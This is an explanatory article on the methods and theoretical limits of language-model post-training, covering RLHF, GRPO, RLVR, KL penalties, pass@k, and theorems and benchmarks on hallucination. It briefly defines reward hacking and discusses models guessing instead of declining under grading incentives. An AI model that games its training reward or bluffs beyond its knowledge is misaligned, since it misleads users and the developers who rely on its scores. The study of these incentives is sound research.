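# What post-training of language models can and cannot do, and why no general limit has been proved

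## What is post-training, and what would a bound on it say?

Post-training is the part of building a large language model that comes after the model has learned to predict text. It turns a program that continues documents into one that answers questions, follows instructions, writes working code or refuses dangerous requests. Developers mainly do this by training the model to imitate example answers, or by letting it produce its own answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the term to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

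Researchers disagree about how much post-training can do. Some think it gives models new abilities, while others think it is mostly elicitation, meaning that it makes a model reliably use abilities it already has. They also disagree about whether it can ensure good behaviour. A proof that post-training cannot achieve some stated result would settle part of the argument. Theorists have such proofs for particular methods under particular assumptions, but nobody has one for post-training as a whole.

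### The base model

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, the program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, as Lambert's *Lecture 1* describes. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Every method below changes $\pi$.

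Pre-training adjusts a model's parameters (billions to trillions of numbers) over an enormous body of text, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The result is a base model. It contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. Given a question, it may produce an answer or five more questions, since web pages contain lists of questions too. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) tested base models on school mathematics and had to include eight worked examples in each prompt, because the models could not reliably follow an instruction to answer without examples.

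### Imitation, preferences and checkable answers

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, keeps the pre-training objective but changes the training text. People or other models write good answers to requests, and the model is trained to assign a higher probability to those answers, token by token. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this as the first step in building OpenAI's InstructGPT. They trained the base model, GPT-3, on roughly 13,000 prompts with answers from about 40 contractors.

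Judging two answers is often easier than writing a perfect one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes advantage of that. For InstructGPT the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons. A second network, the reward model, then learned to predict their choices. It gives each answer a number $r(x,y)$, and training fits those numbers to the rule

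$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model of preference. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time; if the scores are equal, they should prefer each answer half the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. In the last step, the language model wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model towards higher scores.

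That adjustment uses the policy-gradient update ("policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, here the language model). In words: sample an answer, score it, compare the score with what the model usually gets on that prompt, then shift the parameters so that a better-than-usual answer becomes more probable and a worse-than-usual one less. In symbols,

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

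where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $A$ is the advantage (the reward minus a baseline such as the average reward on that prompt), and the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which the parameters must move to make $y$ more probable. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, derives the rule from the aim of raising average reward. The gradient of that average is a sum of $r\,\nabla\pi$ over all possible answers. Because $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the sum equals the average of $r\,\nabla\log\pi$ over answers that the model itself samples, and a handful of samples is enough for a rough estimate. Subtracting the baseline reduces the noise without changing the average.

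A common variant is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2025) used in *DeepSeek-R1*. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and the advantage of each is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a right answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 2 of the 16 are right, the mean is 0.125, so each right answer has an advantage of about +2.6 and each wrong one about −0.4. If none of the 16 is right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update. The model may still improve on that question indirectly, since updates from other questions change the same parameters.

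The rewards in that example came from a program. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program wherever one can check the answer, for example by matching the final number or running code against tests. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe that Lambert worked on. In its experiments, the check alone worked better than the check combined with the reward model's score. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical handbook, the check takes almost no compute, returns the same score every time, and is hard to game as long as passing it means doing the task. But RLVR only works for tasks that a program can check, which excludes general helpfulness. Developers use rubrics as a compromise. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) studies "semi-verifiable" rewards, for which a judge model marks each item on a weighted checklist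 as met or unmet and the reward is the weighted sum.

Any of these rewards can be an outcome reward, which scores only the finished answer, or a process reward, which scores the steps leading to it. DeepSeek used outcome rewards. It took a base model with no instruction tuning and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a fixed layout, without constraining how it reasoned. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

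### The penalty for moving away

A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and it is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from. A language model that chases its score far enough will find such answers. That is reward hacking: scoring well on the training reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. The usual precaution in RLHF is to charge the model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning:

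$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence in the second term is the average, over answers that the new model gives, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. It is zero when nothing has changed. The number $\lambda$ sets the price: a large $\lambda$ keeps the model close to home, and a small one lets it go after reward. (Many papers write $\beta$ for it.)

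The problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) put to use in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}.$$

Take each answer's old probability, multiply it by $\exp(\text{reward}/\lambda)$, and divide by the total $Z(x)$ so that everything again adds up to 1. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the right answers grow by a factor $e^{1/\lambda}$ and the wrong ones stay as they were before the division. If the reference is a base model that gets a question right one time in ten, then at $\lambda = 1$ the new success rate is $0.1e/(0.1e + 0.9)$, or about 0.23. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000 and the rate goes above 0.999. The same sum for rarer successes gives:

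| Success rate before | After, λ = 1 | After, λ = 0.1 | After, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | more than 0.999 | more than 0.999 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 0.96 | more than 0.999 |
| one in a million | 0.0000027 | 0.02 | 0.998 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the simplest provable limit on post-training. A success rate of zero stays at zero for every $\lambda$, because zero times any factor is zero. But in the row above, a success rate of one in a million rises to near-certainty if the penalty is light enough.

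Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the solution to express the reward as $r = \lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda \log Z(x)$. The $Z$ term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry rule, which uses only differences in reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, and it learns only from the answers already in its data set.

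Reasoning models are mostly trained with a weaker KL penalty. DeepSeek set its KL coefficient at 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the point from which divergence was measured also moved. Lambert reports that many reasoning runs now omit the penalty. Taken at face value, a coefficient of 0.001 lets the odds of a right answer grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$, which is too large to constrain any measurable success rate. (GRPO rescales its rewards, so the coefficient corresponds only loosely to this factor.) The limit on such a run is whether right answers appear among the samples.

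### Zero, nearly zero, and pass@k

No real model fits the bottom row of the table, because the last operation in a language model, the softmax, turns arbitrary scores into probabilities that are all greater than zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash* that every finite answer that the generation rules permit has some chance of appearing, including a correct proof of a theorem the model has never seen. Exact zeros arise only when the sampling software cuts off unlikely tokens.

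So the useful question is how rare the right answers are. Coverage is the probability that a base model gives to correct answers. A model's effective support is the set of answers that it gives often enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, stresses that this set depends on the sampling settings and the computing budget as well as on the model. If the model gets a question right one time in ten, 81% of GRPO's groups of 16 samples contain at least one right answer. At one in a thousand the figure is 1.6%, and at one in a million it is 0.0016%. The formula in the last section treats the three cases alike if $\lambda$ is small enough, but a training run is much less likely to sample the rarer right answers.

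The standard measurement is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that answers a question correctly 1% of the time has a pass@256 of $1 - 0.99^{256}$, or about 92%, on that question. Benchmark scores are harder to interpret because they average over questions. A model with a pass@1 of 1% might solve every question one time in a hundred, which gives a pass@256 of 92%, or it might always solve one question in a hundred and never the rest, which gives a pass@256 of 1%. Reinforcement learning has far more room to improve the first model, because it can reward occasional correct answers on every question.

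The measure can mislead in both directions. When a question has few possible answers, a model can succeed at a large $k$ by guessing, as Qu points out. Failure at a large $k$ also doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. If 8,192 attempts all fail, the usual 95% confidence bound puts the true rate below about 0.04%, so a training run that generates millions of answers could still produce many correct ones.

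### Where pre-training stops

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and post-training. It is further next-token training on selected data, such as mathematics, code or text in the format of instructions. *OctoThinker* (2025) describes its computation and data requirements as falling between those of the other two stages, and reports that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job advertisement in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term still has no standard definition. One purpose of mid-training is to prepare a model for reinforcement learning by bringing the necessary skills, or whole solutions, within its effective support.

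Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It also makes post-training hard to define, but for a different reason. The method is often plain imitation, like instruction tuning, but the information in the examples comes from a second model's whole training history. DeepSeek used distillation to pass its large model's reasoning on to several small models, which then did better than the ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

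The line between pre-training and post-training is therefore a convention, and developers use methods from each stage in the other. Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary pre-training updates into InstructGPT's reinforcement learning to stop the model getting worse at other language tasks. Definitions of mid-training often allow instruction-style examples, which two years earlier would have counted as post-training. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) moves reinforcement learning into the middle stage. Bansal and colleagues trained a model of 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and applied reinforcement learning to the copies. A copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to about 18% on school mathematics problems, with one attempt per problem. From 10 billion tokens on, reinforcement learning alone did about as well as the usual sequence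 of instruction tuning followed by reinforcement learning. These results show that the usual order isn't required, though they come from one small model on one kind of task, and some runs on the earliest copies did not improve at all.

The order can still matter to the result. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites safety research in which behaviour that a model learned in pre-training was harder to remove afterwards than behaviour it learned later. A stated limit on post-training should name the starting model exactly, because moving a thousand worked solutions between pre-training and post-training changes what the base model can do, while the finished product may stay much the same.

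### From InstructGPT to 2026

InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022 with its sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning. It drew notice because labellers preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Later recipes were larger. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, *Tulu 3* used about a million instruction examples and a million preference pairs, and finished with a small round of RLVR on some 10,000 prompts. OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 made that last step the centre of the process. These are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and large-scale reinforcement learning shapes that working. DeepSeek's released model was trained to imitate a set of reasoning samples, then trained with reinforcement learning, then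 trained to imitate the best of its own outputs (rejection sampling), and then trained with reinforcement learning again.

In 2026 several leading post-training recipes use specialist models. Developers train separate copies of one instruction-tuned model for mathematics, coding, tool use and so on, mostly by reinforcement learning. They then distil these teachers into a single student model, which learns from the teachers' assessments of its outputs. Kimi K3 had nine teachers, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each had more than ten. Practice varies. GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

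The tasks have grown as well. A chart in Lambert's slides shows that in one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a software engineering problem took 93 minutes and 249 turns. The same slides include an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026, pre-training falls from 67% to 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing, while post-training and reinforcement learning rise from 5% to 55%. The latest quarters are projections, but even with a large error, post-training would still have the larger share.

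### The form of a bound

An experiment can show that a certain method failed on a certain model. An impossibility bound covers methods that nobody has tried yet, and it has this general form:

> No method in class M, starting from base model B, with feedback F and budget C, reaches result G.

Each letter must be defined before the sentence means anything. M might be policy-gradient training with outcome rewards, or any procedure at all. B might be one particular model, every model with a given coverage, or a model a theorist constructed to be hard for the method. F is what the method may learn from, such as comparisons, right-or-wrong verdicts, worked solutions or a stronger model's outputs. C can measure samples, comparisons, computing time or distance from the starting point. G might be an ability, such as solving half the problems in some set, or a guarantee, such as never giving instructions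 for a weapon.

The bottom row of the table fits the form. M is maximising reward under a KL penalty, B is a model that gives right answers exactly zero probability, F is a right-or-wrong reward, C is unlimited, and G is any success at all. The proof takes one line, but no softmax model that samples without a cut-off meets the condition on B.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple, 2026) gives a stronger example. It derives the largest possible gain in average reward for a given KL distance from the starting model. At the optimum, the gain equals $\lambda$ times the sum of the two KL divergences, from new model to old and from old to new. In the worked example, where $\lambda = 1$, the success rate rose from 0.10 to 0.232. That gain of 0.132 is the sum of the two divergences, 0.073 and 0.059. Here M includes every possible procedure,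 so none can produce a model that stays within a KL distance of 0.073 from that starting point and is right more than about 23% of the time.

The theorem is limited by its choice of C, which is a distance. A developer who accepts a distance of 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) can have a model that is right every time. The theorem also takes the reward as given, so a high score is only as useful as the reward. Proved bounds tend to be broad in one of M, C and G and narrow in another. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of the theory of language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) call the field's understanding "disproportionately nascent" compared with its engineering. No one has proved a theorem that lets M range over all of post-training, measures C in computing power, and makes G an ability or a safeguard that people care about.

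## What can instruction tuning teach a model?

Instruction tuning trains a base model on example answers, which can contain anything, including new facts and worked mathematics. But the best-known hypothesis about post-training is that a model learns little from them except style. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and skill in pre-training, and alignment (here, instruction tuning and RLHF) teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough to teach that.

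Zhou and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on exactly 1,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning, and called the result LIMA. They took 750 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and added 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers kept to the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples.

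That is a strong result for only a thousand examples, but the test was favorable to the hypothesis. Many of the prompts asked for advice, recipes or stories, and people choosing between two such answers are partly judging style.

### Format and skill

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned Llama and Mistral base models on tasks with right answers, using between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps. Scores followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is the score, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by $10^{0.2}$, or about 1.6. The law must eventually break down, since no score can pass 100%, but performance kept improving beyond the few hundred examples at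 which the hypothesis would suggest it levels off.

They also trained two versions of Llama 3 8B, each on a different set of 1,000 examples, and tested both on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Tuning examples | Correct answers | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| LIMA's general examples | 14.7% | 84.4% |
| Mathematics examples | 46.5% | 0.24% |

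The judge overwhelmingly preferred the model that was usually wrong. This weakens LIMA's main evidence, because Zhou and colleagues had relied on the same sort of comparison, with crowd workers and with GPT-4. (On multi-step questions the judge did favour the more accurate model.)

To find out what the extra examples were teaching, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared within 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic mistakes kept falling as the data grew. So the hypothesis describes format well but mathematics badly. The 2025 study *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* reaches a similar view by looking at individual tokens. It accepts that much of the difference between base and tuned models lies in a small set of stylistic words, but suggests that reasoning is less superficial.

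The tuned models may not have learned new mathematics. A base model that solves a problem one time in ten can already solve it, and tuning might only make it succeed more often. Raghavendra and colleagues report accuracy but not pass@k, so their results fit either explanation.

### How much information does tuning add?

Part of the disagreement is over words, since Zhou and colleagues did not define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a definition that one can measure, at least roughly. Take a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with parameters $\theta$. The complexity of the task given the model is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target when it can use the model freely:

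$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\,\text{len}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}.$$

The program must contain everything it adds to the model, whether that is a prompt, a compressed set of training examples or a patch to the parameters. The hypothesis is then that short programs can perform many hard tasks if they have access to a pre-trained model.

Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the team searched for short programs and reported the best they found. Without such a program, the three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program, the size of an ordinary image, raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

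This answers Raghavendra and colleagues by including the target score in the claim. Reaching 72% can take very little information even if the last few points take a lot. The same experiments also show post-training doing more than making the base model's existing abilities easier to use. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the best score any program got from the base model was 58.4%, and that program was about 6 gigabytes long. After the developers' post-training, the best score was 82.8%, and making the program longer than about a kilobyte barely raised the score. Some of the gain may come from training on similar problems, since the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

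The definition also ignores computation, since it counts only the bits in a program. A few kilobytes of code that run reinforcement learning for a month would count as a short program, whatever the model learned in that month. Low complexity therefore shows that an adaptation has a short description, but not that the base model already had the skill. The source of the examples also matters, because distillation from a stronger model can widen the set of problems a model solves.

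### Teaching new facts

Facts that a base model never learned make a cleaner test, because tuning can't be bringing out knowledge the model already had. To find such facts, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, put each question to Google's PaLM 2-S base model under ten different prompts. They took the most likely answer and 16 random samples for each prompt, and classed the fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

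The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the team stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done no harm. Accuracy fell with further training. With a training set of only unknown facts, test accuracy fell from 37.5% at the best stopping point to 25.8% once the model had memorised the set, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the base model had answered reliably. Training on where places are also led to more errors on unrelated kinds of question, such as who founded what.

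Gekhman and colleagues took this as support for the view that models get their facts in pre-training and learn to use them in tuning. They also thought the choice of examples affected more than style, because the best training set consisted of facts the model got right only some of the time. They suspected that the errors came from the model learning a habit of giving answers its own knowledge did not support.

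Later work suggests another cause and a partial fix. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The smallest model learned about 95% of the new facts, but its accuracy on old facts outside the training set fell about 15 points from its peak. When the team added a penalty for moving away from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, much like the KL penalty in RLHF, the drop shrank to about 2 points and the model learned almost as many new facts.

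To find out why learning new facts can damage what a model already knows, Kaplan and colleagues invented facts about made-up entities. When the entities had name-like labels, such as "Bergadena" for a town, learning about them damaged what the model knew about real places. When the labels were random codes, learning a million new facts did almost no damage. A habit of guessing or a shortage of storage would be hard to reconcile with this difference, since either should cause damage with both kinds of label. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way.

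Tuning can add facts, with drawbacks that depend on the method. But a model that can repeat a fact it was trained on may not be able to use it well. Raghavendra and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B 100 news events from after its training data ended, then asked questions that needed one further step, such as naming the father of the artist with the year's most streamed song. The base model got 37% of these right after learning the events. A version tuned on multi-step questions before learning the events got 55%. The test is small, but the earlier tuning contained none of the news, so it improved the model's ability to use the facts.

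### A theorem about base models

Base models make things up even before any tuning, and Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that they must do so for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from other facts. An example is what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday.

The proof applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in Kalai and Vempala's sense, if the statements it produces with a given probability appear, on average, that often in the kind of text it was trained on. Calibration concerns only these frequencies, so a calibrated model may have no information about whether a particular statement is true.

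The argument rests on an estimate due to Alan Turing. Suppose that 20% of the statements in a large sample occur exactly once. Then about 20% of the next statements from the same source will be ones that the sample did not contain. A calibrated model has to give at least about that much probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. In the simplest version, with 99% confidence,

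$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; S - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents, $S$ is the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by $n$, and $F/H$ is the ratio of true statements to plausible false ones. Take a million documents, 200,000 facts that occur once, and a million falsehoods for every truth. A perfectly calibrated model then makes things up at least $0.2 - 0.0003 - 0.007$, or about 19%, of the time. With a miscalibration of 0.15 the guaranteed minimum falls to about 4%, and at 0.2 the formula gives no minimum at all.

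The theorem does not cover arithmetic, which follows rules, or facts that the training text repeats. Kalai and Vempala note that most published articles appear in many places, so they find no statistical reason for a model to invent references, though models often did. The version above also assumes that, on average, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and equally likely to come up. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about how often they come up, the error term grows with the size of the training text until the bound is vacuous.

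In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extend the result to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The 20% minimum is for very large samples. Their formula gives a minimum of about 18% with 100 million training examples and less than 8% with a million. They also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to 20%, so the bound can't be raised by much.

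### Why the theorem does not bind a model that declines

A program that always replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood. Kalai and colleagues mention a more useful one, which looks up answers to a fixed list of questions in a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and declines everything else. These programs are not counterexamples, because they are not calibrated.

The birthday example shows how the terms cancel. Suppose the training text answers 80% of the questions that people ask and never contains the words "I don't know". A model that answers those questions correctly and says "I don't know" to the other 20% makes no errors. But it puts 20% of its probability on a reply that the text never contains, so its miscalibration is 0.2. Ignoring the small terms, the bound is $0.2 - 0.2 = 0$.

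Pre-training pushes a model towards calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that if a model systematically gave too much or too little probability to the statements it rated as likely, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, so training should already have made the correction. Post-training doesn't have to preserve calibration. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which both papers reprint, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. In the general form of a bound, calibration is part of M, so the theorem covers every method that ends in a calibrated model, with any amount of computing power. It doesn't cover post-training that leaves a model uncalibrated.

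Training a model to say "I don't know" can also make it decline questions that it could have answered. In one experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unknown facts with "I don't know". Out of 100 test questions, the resulting model got about 36 right and 22 wrong, and declined 41. The ordinary version, with training stopped at its best point, got 43 right and 57 wrong. The change removed more than half of the errors but also lost some correct answers.

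### Grading that rewards a guess

A model can learn to decline, but finished products still guess when they are unsure. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, so guessing has a better expected score than declining, however unsure the model is. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for declining and the tenth gave partial credit.

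Training itself can create the same incentive. Suppose a checker in RLVR gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. If one guess in a group of 16 answers happens to be right, the group's mean reward is above zero, so an honest "I don't know" gets the same negative advantage as a wrong guess. The update then makes the model less likely to say "I don't know" to that question when it doesn't know the answer.

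Their remedy is to state a confidence target $t$ in the instructions and charge $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for an answer that has a probability $p$ of being right is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a target of 90% a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 3 points on average by answering, and one that is 95% sure would gain half a point. This account of why bluffing persists is an argument about incentives, and no theorem stands behind it. If it is right, developers who change the rewards should see the behaviour change.

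### What the AA-Omniscience rate measures

When Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that evaluates AI models, launched its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark, it gave much the same diagnosis as Kalai and colleagues. The benchmark has 6,000 factual questions in six fields, and its main score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals.

The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", and the name invites a misreading. The rate is not the share of all answers that are false. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* defines it as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct, refusals included:

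$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{declined}}.$$

The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it fails to give the right one. Suppose two models each get 60 questions out of 100 right. One with a rate of 60% would give 24 wrong answers and decline 16 questions, while one with a rate of 5% would give 2 wrong answers and decline 38.

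A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since one that declined every question would score 0%. In one 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%. Conversely, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives GPT-5 at high effort an accuracy of 39%, joint best at the time, and a hallucination rate of 81%, or about 49 wrong answers for every 39 right ones. OpenAI's own measure has the same name but is not comparable. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the company first gave the rate for GPT-6 Astra as 4.2% and changed it to 2% within hours.

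A model can make far fewer wrong guesses with little loss of accuracy, as two of Google's models show. Artificial Analysis measured an accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The earlier model's hallucination rate was 88%, and The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the later one's was 38 percentage points lower. Out of 100 questions, that is a fall from about 39 wrong answers to about 22. These figures don't show which part of Google's training was responsible.

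Grading has also begun to discourage guessing. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's overall ranking gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions correctly, gets 20% wrong and declines to answer the other 20%. Under those weights, one more guess would raise its expected overall score only if it were at least 77% sure of the answer.

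## Does reinforcement learning give models new abilities?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model happens to produce, which is a reason to suspect that it makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should solve some that its base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets. They had to limit the number of attempts, and they tested up to 1,024.

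### The crossing curves

The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 8B. They compared each model with a version trained with reinforcement learning, mostly GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. The six benchmarks ranged in difficulty from GSM8K to the 2024 AIME. Similar experiments on programming and on questions about images started from instruction-tuned models.

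The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On the AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

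A small example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and the other never, so its pass@1 is 45% and its pass@256 is 50%. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in their accuracy charts, where training increased both the number of problems the model nearly always solved and the number it never solved.

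They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six reinforcement learning algorithms to see whether the choice of algorithm mattered. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Omni-MATH is a set of olympiad problems, split into training and test parts. MATH500 is an easier set not used in training.

| | Omni-MATH test, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH test, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
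|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| Six algorithms, lowest to highest | 23.8–28.1 | 67.0–69.7 | 73.5–75.6 | 96.4–97.4 |
| One of them (GRPO), trained for 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The algorithms differ little. All of them leave a gap of more than 40 points on Omni-MATH between what the trained model solves in one attempt and what the base model solves in 256, so they fall well short even of making the base model's rare successes reliable. But the results at 256 attempts are less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. All six trained models finished slightly above the base model on MATH500, and three of the six did on Omni-MATH. The differences are small, and the base model might have overtaken the trained models with more attempts. Only longer training pushed pass@256 clearly below its starting point.

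Yue and colleagues also checked how much probability the base model gives to the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity,

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens. It equals 1 if the model predicted every token with certainty, and it rises as the tokens become less expected. On two AIME problems, the trained model's answers had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers. The team concluded that the base model's distribution already contained the reasoning.

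That evidence is weaker than it looks, because perplexity averages over tokens. If a solution of 1,000 tokens has one decisive step to which the base model gives a chance of one in a million, that step raises the perplexity by only 1.4% compared with a step the model was certain to take. A base model can therefore predict nearly all of a solution well and still be very unlikely to generate it.

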